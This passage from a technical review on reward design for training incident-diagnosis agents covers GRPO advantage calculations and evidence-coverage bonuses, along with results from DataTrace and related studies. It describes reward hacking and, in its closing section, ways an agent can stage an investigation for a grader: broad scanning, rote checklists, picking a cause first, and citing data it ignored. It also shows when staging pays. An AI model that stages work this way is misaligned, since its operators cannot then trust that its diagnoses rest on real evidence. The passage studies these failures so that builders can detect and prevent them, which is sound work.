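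Any of the three can make investigation worth more than guessing. In the earlier example, a quick guess was right 90% of the time, a full investigation was right 95% of the time, and the extra calls cost 0.1. Suppose the guess covers a third of the evidence, the investigation covers all of it, and both weights are 1. The average rewards are then:

| Form | Guess | Investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.90 | 0.85 |
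| Gate at 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Conditional bonus | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Additive | 1.23 | 1.85 |

The bonus encourages investigation even if the agent's guess is always right. On the renamed columns in the DataTrace pilot, GPT-5 made no mistakes and covered 37% of the evidence on average, so it would earn 1.37 per run with the bonus. A full investigation would earn 2, minus the penalty for the calls.

These averages show which behavior earns more reward in the long run. But training uses a few attempts at a time, and with so few, the three evidence rewards behave quite differently.

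### How GRPO uses the rewards

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several attempts at the same task as its estimate, which saves memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per mathematics question, and Kwok and colleagues used 12 per broken pipeline.

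An attempt with reward R gets an advantage of (R − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is R − b from the earlier example, divided by σ, so attempts with above-average rewards still become more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

To keep the model from changing too much at once, the program limits how much one update can increase the training objective by changing any token's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting from a fixed reference version. Kwok and colleagues also limit advantages to between -3 and 3, and train only on the text the agent wrote, not on the data its tools returned.

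*VeriGate* (2026) points out that every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it was useful, and that the model learns nothing from a group of attempts whose rewards are all equal.

### One group of four attempts

Suppose an agent attempts a task four times, with the results shown below. Both weights are 1 and the gate requires coverage of at least 0.5. The advantages are:

| Attempt | Outcome only | Gate | Conditional bonus | Additive |
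|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, coverage 1 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.35 | +1.27 |
| Correct, coverage 1/3 | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 | +0.35 |
| Wrong, coverage 1 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.96 | −0.12 |
| Wrong, coverage 0 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.96 | −1.50 |

Under the conditional bonus, for example, the rewards are 2, 1.33, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.83 and their standard deviation is 0.87, so the unsupported correct answer gets (1.33 − 0.83)/0.87 = +0.58.

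The bonus therefore still reinforces the unsupported answer, though less than the supported one. Raising w_g cannot change that in this group, because the unsupported answer earns w_c + w_g/3 and the group's average is w_c/2 + w_g/3, a difference of w_c/2 whatever the value of w_g. The unsupported answer is above average because the two wrong answers earn nothing and pull the average down.

The unsupported answer's advantage falls as the agent's other attempts improve. If the attempt with full coverage and a wrong answer had been correct, the unsupported answer would have earned the average reward, and its advantage would have been zero. If all three other attempts had been correct with full coverage, its advantage would have been −1.73. The bonus therefore discourages guessing mainly on tasks that the agent can usually solve with evidence.

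Early in training, guesses may also outnumber investigations. Suppose a group of eight has one fully supported correct answer, three correct guesses with coverage of 1/3, and four wrong answers with no evidence. Under the bonus, the supported answer gets +1.61 and the three correct guesses get +0.75 each. Together the guesses get +2.25, so the update can increase guessing more than investigating.

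The gate avoids this by treating a correct guess like any other failure, but it gives the agent less to learn from. Suppose an agent is right in 30% of its attempts and has enough evidence in a third of those. About 6% of groups of eight attempts will contain no correct answer, but 43% will contain no answer that passes the gate, so all the rewards in that 43% will be zero.

If the gate required complete evidence, an agent could not pass with only the facts that are easiest to find, but fewer attempts would pass. A builder could start with the bonus and switch to a strict gate once the agent regularly supports its answers with evidence.

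### Groups that cannot teach the difference

An evidence reward teaches an agent to prefer investigation over guessing only if its attempts include both. If every correct answer in a group has complete evidence, they all earn the same reward under the bonus. Training reinforces them relative to the wrong answers, but not relative to successful guesses, because the group contains none. If every correct answer has a coverage of 1/3, they also earn equal rewards, and the group contains no better-supported answer for training to reinforce more strongly.

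Kwok and colleagues found both situations in DataTrace. They first chose fault types that the agent found difficult, null values and duplicate keys, and collected 36 groups of 12 attempts. All 60 correct answers were supported, so none of the 36 groups contained a correct guess to compare with a correct investigation. They then chose renamed columns, which the agent often diagnosed correctly but supported only about half the time. This time, 12 of the 36 groups contained both supported and unsupported correct answers.

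Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, could diagnose renamed columns but almost never inspected enough evidence. Its groups contained no supported correct answers to reinforce, and its rate of unsupported answers barely changed after two rounds of training.

Larger groups help if the agent investigates occasionally. When 5% of attempts are correct and supported by evidence, a group of 12 has a 46% chance of containing at least one such attempt. At 1%, the chance is only 11%, and the builder probably needs another way to get the agent to investigate before an evidence reward can reinforce that behavior.

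The gate gives zero to a correct answer with a coverage of 1/3, the same as to one with no evidence, because both are below the cut-off. The bonus gives the first answer more than the second, so the agent has a reason to examine a little more evidence.

When every attempt is correct, dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences in coverage matter as much as large ones. Suppose three attempts have full coverage and the fourth has 0.75. The fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had covered no evidence. Changing the size of w_g doesn't change this advantage, because w_g multiplies both the difference in reward and the standard deviation.

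Some versions of GRPO avoid this. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the same example, the fourth attempt would get −0.19 with coverage of 0.75 and −0.75 with no evidence. A builder who wants w_g to control how strongly evidence affects training should consider this version.

### Credit for a well-investigated wrong answer

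An agent can collect all the evidence it needs and still draw the wrong conclusion, as Qwen3-14B did in 21.7% of its OnlineBoutique cases. The first three forms give such an attempt the same advantage as a wrong answer without any evidence. Because GRPO applies one advantage to the whole attempt, training discourages the useful queries along with the mistaken conclusion. The additive reward almost removes this effect in the group of four, where the wrong answer with all the evidence gets −0.12 and the one without any gets −1.50.

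The additive form helps most on tasks the agent never solves. If four wrong attempts have coverages of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the other forms give them all zero and the agent learns nothing. The additive form gives them +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the agent can learn to find the evidence before it can interpret it. This could help with faults like the hard ones on TrainTicket, which GPT-5 never diagnosed correctly.

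The drawback is that the agent can earn much of the reward without diagnosing anything. A wrong answer earns more than a correct one whenever

w_g × (coverage of the wrong answer − coverage of the correct answer) > w_c

In the group of four, the difference in coverage between the well-investigated wrong answer and the unsupported correct one is 2/3, so the wrong answer ranks higher if w_g is more than 1.5 times w_c. With w_c = 1 and w_g = 2, for example, the wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.31 and the unsupported correct one gets zero. Training would then reinforce the wrong conclusion along with the investigation, because both get the same advantage.

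One argument for this ranking is that the investigation will still find useful evidence when the same symptom has a different cause. But an agent that misreads complete evidence needs to learn to interpret it better. Keeping w_g below w_c is safer. Coverage can differ by at most 1, so a correct answer then always earns more than a wrong one.

A builder could also use the additive form only for groups with no correct answers, and the conditional bonus for the rest. The agent would still learn from tasks it cannot solve, and a wrong answer would never compete with a correct one in the same group. Kwok and colleagues did not test this combination.

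Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026) also give credit for the route to a diagnosis in *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*. They used 819 recorded trajectories to train a policy that advises an agent on which component to examine next. A language-model judge compared the failure's path in each diagnosis with the true path and gave the diagnosis an F1 score from 0 to 100. They ranked the trajectories either by this score alone or by its average with a root-cause score, which was 100 for the right component and 0 otherwise.

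With the average, a trajectory that names the right component scores at least 50 and one that names the wrong component scores at most 50, so a wrong answer can never rank above a right one. The average is like an additive reward with equal weights. Ranking by the path score alone could place a wrong answer above a right one.

Yang and colleagues then trained a neural network to assign each turn a reward so that higher-ranked trajectories received higher totals. Only the ranking mattered, so the judge's scores did not have to be precise. In their tests, these learned rewards led to better guidance than a single reward for naming the right component. But the judge scored the path the agent reported, so an agent could get credit for a plausible path it had never checked.

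### Penalties for false leads and queries

Kwok and colleagues also subtract a penalty, w_d, when the agent blames a decoy. With the conditional bonus, the full reward is

R = 1[correct] × (w_c + w_g × coverage) − w_d × 1[blamed a decoy]

This does not necessarily discourage guessing. Suppose that in the group of four, the well-investigated wrong answer named a decoy and w_d is 0.5. Its advantage falls from −0.96 to −1.21, while the advantage of the unsupported correct answer rises from +0.58 to +0.62. The agent that examined all the evidence and answered wrongly now gets a lower advantage than the one that answered wrongly without examining any, which gets −0.71.

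The penalty deters guessing only if agents that guess sometimes blame the decoy, so the decoy must be something they would notice. One decoy in DataTrace's comparison of task generators is a misleading issue report, which may not mislead many agents. On a separate set of 43 tasks, GPT-5 opened the issue tracker in only 3.5% of runs, and two smaller models never opened it. Agents that guess would probably blame a misleading detail in the build log more often.

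A penalty for queries has the opposite risk, since it can exceed the reward that investigating adds. If a case has n required facts, each one the agent finds adds w_g/n to the reward for a correct diagnosis. With w_g = 1 and seven facts, that is about 0.14. If the agent needs two or three calls to find each fact, a penalty of 0.06 per call could cancel the gain. Under the conditional bonus, an agent that solves the task only half the time gets half as much credit per fact on average, so even a penalty of 0.03 could be too high.

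Query penalties also have more influence as the agent improves. Suppose all four attempts are correct and fully supported, three with six calls and one with seven. Even if the penalty is only 0.01 per call, the longest attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 after division by the standard deviation. Training would then push the agent to make fewer calls, even when an extra check would be sensible. Penalizing only exact repeats, or calls beyond a generous limit, would do less harm.

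DataTrace's general reward formula includes both a query penalty and the evidence F1. In the exchange-rate example, the agent that checked false leads had a lower evidence F1 than the one that skipped a required table. Coverage is a better evidence term, with a small query penalty subtracted separately.

### Paying for each fact as it appears

So far, the grader has calculated the reward after the agent submits its diagnosis. It could also give credit during the investigation, each time the agent sees a required fact. The grader would then have to record which facts the agent has already seen, so that the agent earns no further credit by repeating a query.

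In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving toward a goal without keeping track of its overall progress, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. An incident agent rewarded for every useful query could do the same by repeating one.

Kwok and colleagues describe a solution called a reward machine. This is a program with a fixed set of states, which record what evidence the agent has seen, and rules for moving between them. The exchange-rate case has three required objects, so the machine needs eight states to cover every combination. If w_g is 1, it might work like this:

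| Agent's action | Evidence seen so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the rates | Rates | 1/3 |
| Opens the rates again | Rates | 0 |
| Opens the payments | Rates, payments | 1/3 |
| Opens the revenue table | All three | 1/3 |
| Names the rates as the cause | All three | w_c |

The machine accepts an investigation only if the agent confirms the cause after seeing all the required evidence. Kwok and colleagues present the machine as a formal description of their grader. In their main training experiment, they used the simpler calculation at the end of each attempt.

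Rewarding evidence earlier in an attempt makes no difference in ordinary GRPO, which adds up each attempt's rewards and gives every step the same advantage. The evidence rewards add up to w_g × coverage whether or not the final diagnosis is correct, so rewarding each fact as it appears is equivalent to using the additive reward, unless a wrong answer cancels those rewards.

The timing matters only if the training method treats steps differently. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, keeps GRPO's advantage for the outcome and adds a separate one for each step:

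step's advantage = outcome advantage + α × process advantage

The process advantage compares the step's reward with the rewards of all steps in the group, and α sets how much it counts. In incident diagnosis, this could discourage a wrong conclusion without discouraging the useful queries before it.

To see how, suppose the two attempts with full coverage in the group of four each made three useful queries, the unsupported correct attempt made one useful query, and the fourth made one useless query. Each then submitted a diagnosis. With α = 1 and a reward of 1/3 for each new fact, each useful query in the full-coverage attempt with the wrong diagnosis gets −0.15 instead of −1, while its submission gets −2.18.

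However, the correct submissions get −0.18, because submitting a diagnosis reveals no new evidence and so counts as a below-average step. A builder can avoid discouraging correct answers by leaving submissions out of the process advantage or by choosing a smaller α.

Some queries are useful only because of what they lead to. Listing the source files in the slow-catalog case would not reveal the delay, but it would help the agent find the file that does. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that can reward such a query, because each step's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from that step onward.

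### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards during a task can change which behavior is best overall. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this with a method now called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

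F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy that was best without these rewards is still best with them. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer can make further assumptions about the task.

For an evidence reward, the natural potential is w_g × coverage. Coverage depends on everything the agent has seen, and *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the history of visited states. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential must also be zero when the task ends, so the agent loses its evidence credit when it submits a diagnosis.

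In the exchange-rate case with γ = 1 and w_g = 1, an agent that opens all three tables earns 1/3 three times and then loses 1 when it submits. An agent that opens only the rates table earns 1/3 and then loses 1/3. The extra rewards add up to zero for both agents, so each agent's total reward depends only on the outcome and any query penalties.

This guarantee is a disadvantage if the aim is to stop agents from guessing. In the example where guessing earned 0.90 and investigating earned 0.85, potential-based shaping would leave guessing as the best policy. To change that, the builder has to let the agent keep some of the evidence credit. Shaping is more useful when guesses already fail on the training tasks, because it can then help the agent learn more quickly to investigate without changing which policy is best under the outcome reward.

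The guarantee also has practical limits. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states it for a potential that does not change over time, and examines whether such guarantees survive common training techniques such as reward normalization. In ordinary GRPO, potential-based shaping with γ = 1 has no effect because each attempt's extra rewards add up to zero. The four attempts in the worked group therefore get the same advantages (+1, +1, −1 and −1) as under outcome reward alone.

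## What training and prompting have changed

DataTrace provides the most direct test of an evidence reward. Kwok and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, to investigate broken data pipelines. They tried imitation, preference tuning and GRPO, and with each method they measured the unsupported share, which is the share of correct answers for which the agent had inspected less than half of the evidence path.

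### Imitating good investigations

An obvious way to teach investigation is to show the model good examples. Kwok and colleagues generated runs that inspected the evidence path, ruled out the decoys and named the right cause, then fine-tuned the model to reproduce them. They built one training set from the kinds of task on which the model's correct answers most often lacked evidence, and another from the kinds it most often got wrong. They tested each version of the model on about 180 runs with new decoys:

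| Model | Correct | Correct and supported | Unsupported share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.8% | 20.6% | 9.8% |
| Imitation, tasks with unsupported answers | 34.1% | 20.7% | 39.3% |
| The same, then preference tuning | 27.5% | 15.7% | 42.9% |
| Imitation, tasks with wrong answers | 33.9% | 23.9% | 29.5% |
| The same, then preference tuning | 28.3% | 17.2% | 39.2% |

Imitation on the first set raised accuracy by 11 points, but nearly all of the gain came from correct but unsupported answers. The model gave about 37 supported correct answers both before and after training, while its unsupported correct answers rose from about 4 to 24. Average evidence coverage over all runs hardly changed, from 0.834 to 0.840, so a team that tracked only accuracy and average coverage would have judged the training a success.

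The result is surprising because every example the model copied contained a proper investigation. Kwok and colleagues suggest that short, tidy demonstrations taught the model to answer decisively and avoid decoys. It blamed a decoy in 7.2% of runs before training and in none afterwards. But the imitation training never included the model's own guesses or lowered its score for guessing.

Many teams build training sets by running an agent repeatedly and keeping the runs that end in a correct answer. Training on these runs would also teach guessing directly. In a pilot with three OpenAI models, 27% to 33% of the runs that passed such a filter were unsupported. Requiring evidence as well removes those runs but shrinks the training set. For GPT-5-mini, the share of runs that passed fell from 50% to 25%. Kwok and colleagues have not yet compared models trained on the two sets, and their imitation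 result suggests that supported examples alone may not be enough.

Preference tuning should have supplied the missing contrast, because it trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. Kwok and colleagues used 96 pairs for each model. Both runs in a pair ended with the same correct cause, but in the preferred run the model inspected the evidence path first, while in the other it submitted the answer directly.

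The unsupported share rose slightly in both models, by amounts that could be due to chance. A smaller preliminary experiment had shown an improvement, but the larger one did not. One possible reason is that the preferred runs were always longer and used more tools, so the models may have learned to favor those features without learning which evidence a new fault requires. The training pairs also covered only some of the fault types in the test.

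### Reinforcement learning with an evidence bonus

Kwok and colleagues then trained the model on its own attempts, using two rounds of GRPO with the conditional bonus and the penalty for blaming a decoy.

Choosing tasks on which the model's correct answers often lacked evidence produced an unsupported share of 23.8%, compared with 11.3% when choosing tasks the model often got wrong. The comparison used 204 attempts per method, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The aim is sensible, though, because GRPO can only discourage guesses that occur during training.

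On a separate test of about 500 runs, GRPO did much better than an offline method called RWR, which appears to be reward-weighted regression, a form of imitation that gives more weight to higher-scoring runs:

| Model | Correct | Correct and supported | Unsupported share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.2% | 24.4% | 16.3% |
| RWR | 22.7% | 12.2% | 46.5% |
| GRPO with evidence bonus | 36.7% | 34.7% | 5.4% |

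The unsupported share fell by 10.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 17.9). Pooling three random seeds gave a similar fall of 13.2 points. The model also gave more correct answers, so the fall was not simply the result of answering fewer cases correctly. On a renamed column that Kwok and colleagues held out of training, accuracy rose from 35% to 67%, which suggests that the model had not just memorized the names of faulty objects.

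The same test included plain imitation, but its published figures contradict each other. Correct runs are listed as 17.1% of the total, while runs that were correct but unsupported, which are a subset of those, are listed as 20.0%. The earlier experiment with 180 runs is the better source on imitation.

### What outcome reward achieved alone

The evidence bonus pays for the same coverage that the test measures, so it is natural to ask how much of the improvement depended on paying for it. Kwok and colleagues repeated the training on renamed columns with every evidence term removed, leaving a reward for correctness alone:

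| Training on renamed columns | Average coverage | Unsupported share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.426 | 62.2% |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 0.589 | 29.2% |
| GRPO with evidence bonus | 0.625 | 20.8% |

Outcome reward alone achieved about 80% of the reduction without requiring a list of evidence for the training tasks. This is the strongest result in DataTrace in favor of trying outcome reward first.

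Kwok and colleagues suggest that when the model explores for itself, training favors examining the evidence because doing so leads to correct answers. For example, suppose that in a group of 12 attempts, the model investigates in six and gets five right, then guesses in the other six and gets three right. Under outcome reward, each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.71 and each wrong one gets −1.41. The investigations total +2.12 and the guesses total −2.12, so training favors investigation even though the grader never checks for it. Imitation lacks this effect because it never penalizes the model for a wrong guess.

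This explanation holds only if investigations succeed more often than guesses. GPT-5's guesses about renamed columns were always right in the DataTrace pilot, so an outcome reward would have had no wrong guesses to discourage. The control reward also did not penalize queries, and such a penalty could have favored guessing.

The explanation is also untested, since Kwok and colleagues do not report whether the model's investigations were correct more often than its guesses during training. The control covered a single fault type, and they give no confidence interval for the 8.4-point difference between the two rewards. It would take roughly 200 correct answers from each model to distinguish that difference from chance. The experiment supports outcome reward as a serious baseline but does not establish how much the evidence bonus adds.

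### Models and tests that showed little change

The same two rounds of GRPO did not help Qwen2.5-14B, whose groups of attempts contained no supported correct answer to reinforce. Its unsupported share went from 27.6% to 26.3%. Qwen3-8B, another small model that rarely solved these tasks, did not improve either.

The 95% confidence interval for Qwen2.5-14B runs from a fall of 12.2 points to a rise of 9.3, so the result is less conclusive than it looks and doesn't rule out a fall as large as the one in Qwen3-30B. But the missing alternatives are a good reason to expect little from the training. Before paying for a full run, a builder can sample a few groups and check whether any contain both supported and unsupported correct answers.

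The gains were also small on DataTrace's fixed board of 64 tasks, which covers nine fault types. For this test, Kwok and colleagues used models from a longer training loop. Qwen3.6-27B went from 75 correct answers to 77. Ten of its correct answers were unsupported both before and after training, so the unsupported share barely changed, from 13.3% to 13.0%. Qwen3-30B got only 5 answers right both before and after training. The number of those that were supported rose from two to four, which is too small a change to mean much.

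One likely reason for the weaker results is that the training concentrated on tasks where agents were prone to guess, while the board contains many faults that agents either diagnose with proper evidence or cannot diagnose at all. The effect is therefore likely to be smaller on a mixed set of incidents than on the faults chosen for training.

The longer loop itself was unstable. In each round, the program selected tasks on which the current model's correct answers lacked evidence, then trained the model on them with the additive reward. These are the averages over three repetitions, with the variation between repetitions after the ± sign:

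| Round | Correct | Unsupported share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (untrained) | 89.6% | 50.7% ± 11.3 |
| 2 | 97.2% | 18.5% ± 11.2 |
| 3 | 98.6% | 48.2% ± 23.8 |
| 4 | 97.9% | 34.7% ± 2.3 |
| 5 | 98.6% | 30.2% ± 7.9 |
| 6 | 99.3% | 32.8% ± 16.6 |

By round 3, the unsupported share was almost back to its starting level, although accuracy had risen by nine points. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the reversal. The model that did best on evidence came from round 2, after a single round of training.

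Kwok and colleagues also tried keeping a newly trained model only if it beat the current best on a rating that counts supported correct answers as wins. With this rule, the average unsupported share over three repetitions fell from 32.8% to 11.3%. The share did not fall in one repetition, which started at only 15.8%. Keeping the best checkpoint is sensible when training is this noisy, but a model can score best partly through luck, so builders should test the final model on tasks that weren't used to select it.

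### Transfer to new pipelines

An agent that has learned where the evidence lies in one system may not know how to find it in another. To test this, Kwok and colleagues took Qwen3-30B, which they had trained on an online shop's pipeline, and ran it on renamed columns in two pipelines that shared no tables or models with the first:

| Pipeline | Correct before | Correct after | Unsupported share before | Unsupported share after |
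|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 85.4% | 100% | 71.9% | 37.5% |
| Warehouse | 95.3% | 99.3% | 76.5% | 60.8% |

Both reductions are larger than chance would explain, so the model learned something more general than the layout of the first pipeline. In the retail pipeline, the share of all runs that gave a correct answer with enough evidence rose from about 24% to 63%. But in the warehouse pipeline, three in five correct answers still lacked enough evidence after training.

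The untrained model was already right 95% of the time in the warehouse pipeline, so an outcome reward would have had few wrong guesses to discourage. Testing an outcome-only model on the same pipeline would show whether the evidence bonus matters more in such cases, but Kwok and colleagues do not report such a test. Their test kept the fault type the same, so it is evidence of transfer to new systems but not to new kinds of failure.

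### Other diagnosis agents trained by reinforcement learning

Several teams have trained models to diagnose cloud failures, but their rewards are mostly based on what the model writes. The teams do not report how often correct answers lack evidence, so their results show whether process rewards can improve accuracy but not whether they reduce guessing.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpsLLM*, first fine-tuned models on about 15,000 questions and answers about operations, then trained them with GRPO on 1,538 injected faults in OnlineBoutique. A small reward model scored each explanation from 0 to 5, with one point each for criteria such as citing real anomalies and respecting the connections between services. A response earned this score only if it named the right component in the first stage of training, and both the right component and the right fault type in the second. This reward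 resembles the conditional bonus, but it scores the explanation instead of evidence coverage.

Training raised the 32B model's accuracy from 8.7% to 79.0% on 300 new OnlineBoutique faults, and from 6.0% to 32.3% on 365 cases from the AIOps2025 competition, which involve a different system. The 14B model diagnosed 32% of 50 TrainTicket faults, up 10 points from before training. The much lower accuracy on other systems suggests that much of the gain was specific to OnlineBoutique.

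However, a program had already found the anomalies and condensed about 60 MB of telemetry into a 20 KB prompt, so these models learned to interpret evidence but not to gather it. Scoring the models on citing anomalies could discourage them from inventing evidence, but it could not train them to choose the next query.

He and colleagues report that GRPO with rewards for format and final answers alone brought only limited improvement, because the model converged on partly correct answers. They give no figures for this comparison. Their full method also added the two training stages, so the process score may not account for all of its improvement. The scorer agreed closely with two human experts on 200 explanations, but those explanations came from its own training set.

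In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that chooses its next step. They used successful runs from 23 tasks in AIOpsLab, a benchmark of cloud incidents, after removing redundant commands and dead ends. At each step, the 14B model generated several possible next actions, and GRPO compared their scores. A language-model judge supplied most of the score. The reasoning behind the action and the choice of what to examine each counted for 30%, and how accurately the model summarized its previous findings counted for 15%.

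On 63 other tasks with unseen fault types, average success rose from 33.7% to 42.9%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 41.3%. This is encouraging evidence that scoring individual steps can teach an agent to investigate new faults, but the 9-point gain amounts to only about six tasks. Removing dead ends from the training runs may also have removed queries that ruled out other causes, since these can look like dead ends once the cause is known.

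The IBM study by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, compared its learned reward for each turn with a sparse reward, given at the end of a run only if the agent named the right component. They trained a policy with each reward on a "digital twin", a simplified model of the agent's investigation with a limited set of states and actions. A third policy copied the recorded behavior.

They then used each policy to guide an agent through six incidents, with 15 attempts at each. The policies trained on the learned reward had the best average ranks. Those trained on the sparse reward mostly ranked close to the copied behavior and the unguided agent. In one version, the policy removed unpromising components from the agent's queue, which improved diagnosis and cut the text the agent read from 439,000 tokens to 305,000.

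Six incidents is a small sample. The learned reward gave credit at each turn, but it also used the failure path, which the sparse reward did not, and that extra information may have mattered more than the timing of the credit. The language model itself received no training.

*BIRD-RL* (2026) provides a counterexample from SQL debugging. A reward based only on the result of executing the agent's repair did better than three versions that added proxy rewards. The paper attributes this to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. The proxies steered the model toward plausible-looking SQL or good-looking runs instead of repairs that worked. Reinforcement learning with the execution reward helped most on problems that required testing and revising a hypothesis. Leaving out this training lowered the score by 9.33 points on database-management issues but by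 only 0.33 on query-like issues.

The difference from the IBM result may come from how much the outcome check tests. Executing a repair tests many details at once, whereas a model can easily guess a component's name. An additional reward for something closely tied to a sound diagnosis is more useful when the outcome check is weak. *ORACL* (2026) trains a model to find the root cause before adjusting a service's resources, and its outcome check is the kind that is easier to pass by guessing. Its reward combines a match on the faulty Pod, an F-score for the root causes and a check of the output format.

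### Changing the software or the prompt

An agent can also be made to look at more evidence without training. Moving GLM-5.1 from a basic loop to Codex, as described earlier, raised its rate of complete evidence on OnlineBoutique from 68% to 83%. This gain is not directly comparable with the improvement from GRPO, because Wang and colleagues measured complete evidence over all cases, not the unsupported share of correct answers.

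Diagnostic accuracy was similar across the setups that Wang and colleagues compared, so outcome grades would have given little reason to choose among them. Using more computation did not consistently improve the evidence or the accuracy. A builder should therefore test a few existing setups with an evidence checker before training an agent.

Changing the setup does not always help. In a DataTrace pilot, Kwok and colleagues gave GPT-5 models three sets of tools and instructions. The share of runs with unsupported correct answers was 23% for two of them and 20% for the third, even though the third had more than three times the query cost of the cheapest. All three setups showed the agent an error message that often revealed the cause, so the agent could still name it without examining further evidence.

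Teams can also give an agent past experience, such as runbooks (written procedures for handling a type of failure) or retrieved examples of similar incidents. Wang and colleagues found that this can improve diagnosis, but the benefit varied with the model, the system and how the agent reused the experience. An example can lead the agent to the right query or to the cause of an earlier incident that only looks similar. A builder who adds examples should measure the unsupported share again, since an agent that copies an earlier conclusion may become more accurate while checking less.

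General instructions seem to have limited effect. The standard DataTrace prompt told agents to ground their diagnosis in artifacts they had inspected, but 17% of correct answers on the fixed board still lacked enough evidence. The prompt also told agents to be efficient, which may have worked against the first instruction.

A more specific instruction worked much better. Agents rarely opened DataTrace's issue tracker, where users report problems, and hiding the build log raised GPT-5's use of it only from 3.5% to 5.9% of runs. Kwok and colleagues then wrote a prompt that pointed out the tracker and required the agent to trace the problem upstream before answering. These are the results on the warehouse pipeline:

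| Model | Prompt | Opened the tracker | Correct | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Standard | 0% | 46% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini | Specific | 100% | 71% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Standard | 0% | 0% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Specific | 24% | 14% | 0.52 |

A few sentences of instruction raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 25 points. The prompt introduced both a tracker and upstream tracing of the problem, so some of the gain may have come from the tracing. The weaker model often ignored the instruction. For a capable model, this kind of prompt is worth trying before training, because it takes little effort and may show that the agent simply did not know where to look.

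An agent that has been prompted to examine the evidence can still draw the wrong conclusion. In another set of DataTrace tasks, only the user's report stated what the output should have been, and all three models Kwok and colleagues tested opened it every time. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also inspected the entire evidence path in every run, yet GPT-5 named the wrong cause in 30% of runs and GPT-5-mini in 55%. GPT-4o-mini had the same difficulty with a database rule that should have prevented duplicate orders. In all 30 runs, it opened the list of rules, which showed that this rule was not being enforced and that one row violated it, but it never named the rule as the cause.

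## Detecting investigations staged for the grader

GPT-4o-mini opened the list of database rules in every run but never named the broken one, even though it had nothing to gain by opening the list. An agent trained with an evidence reward earns credit for such queries even if it ignores the results. It may learn to stage an investigation, making the queries that earn credit while still choosing its diagnosis from the symptom. The tool record of a staged investigation can look the same as that of a real one, so a program that searches the record for the required evidence will pass both.

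### Forms of staging

The crudest way to stage an investigation is to open as much as possible. In Cloud-OpsBench, extra calls never lower an agent's coverage. This is fair to agents that explore, but it also lets an agent raise its score by opening things at random. The 20-step limit helps, because a TrainTicket case has about 1,700 stored responses, too many to open within the limit.

Coverage gained by broad scanning may not improve the diagnosis. In a DataTrace pilot with GPT-5 models, Kwok and colleagues compared a setup limited to database tools with one built for reading code. The database setup scanned broadly and averaged 0.83 coverage, compared with 0.70 for the code setup. But it was right in 65% of its 40 runs, while the code setup was right in 73%.

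An agent can also run a fixed checklist, making the same queries for every incident of a certain type regardless of the results. Engineers have good reasons to use checklists, but an agent that only follows one is not deciding what to look at next. Wang and colleagues turned GPT-5's successful investigations into runbooks and gave them to three other models. The share of tool calls that produced required evidence fell for all three models on both systems, from an average of 0.58 to 0.42 on OnlineBoutique and from 0.54 to 0.39 on TrainTicket. The rate of complete evidence rose by only about two points on each system. These models were not staging investigations, since they were not rewarded for evidence, but a training reward could entrench a routine like this if it happened to cover the facts that graders often require.

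An agent can stage an investigation more efficiently by choosing a cause first and then collecting evidence to confirm it. The true cause determines which evidence is required, so an agent that guesses correctly can also pick the queries that earn credit. If the guess is wrong, the queries may miss the required evidence, but a reward that depends on a correct answer would have been zero anyway.

If the grader also reads the agent's explanation, the agent can cite data that it fetched but ignored. The citation is accurate, and the data may support the answer, but the agent would have given the same answer without the data.

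An honest check can look like any of these. In the slow-catalog case, a query that shows normal processor use finds no fault but rules out a busy loop. An engineer who suspects a label mismatch and then compares the labels has also picked a cause before checking it, but would drop the idea if the labels matched. A query is honest if some result it could have returned would have changed the diagnosis, or at least the agent's confidence in it. Neither the order of the queries nor the number that found nothing can show whether a query meets this test.

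### When staging pays

Suppose an agent's guess is right 60% of the time and a diagnosis based on the evidence is right 80% of the time. Collecting the evidence takes six queries at a cost of 0.05 each. A staging agent makes the six queries and then submits its guess. If both reward weights are 1 and an immediate guess covers no evidence, the average rewards are:

| Reward | Guess | Stage | Investigate |
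|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, free queries | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Outcome only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Evidence gate | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Conditional bonus | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Additive | 0.60 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

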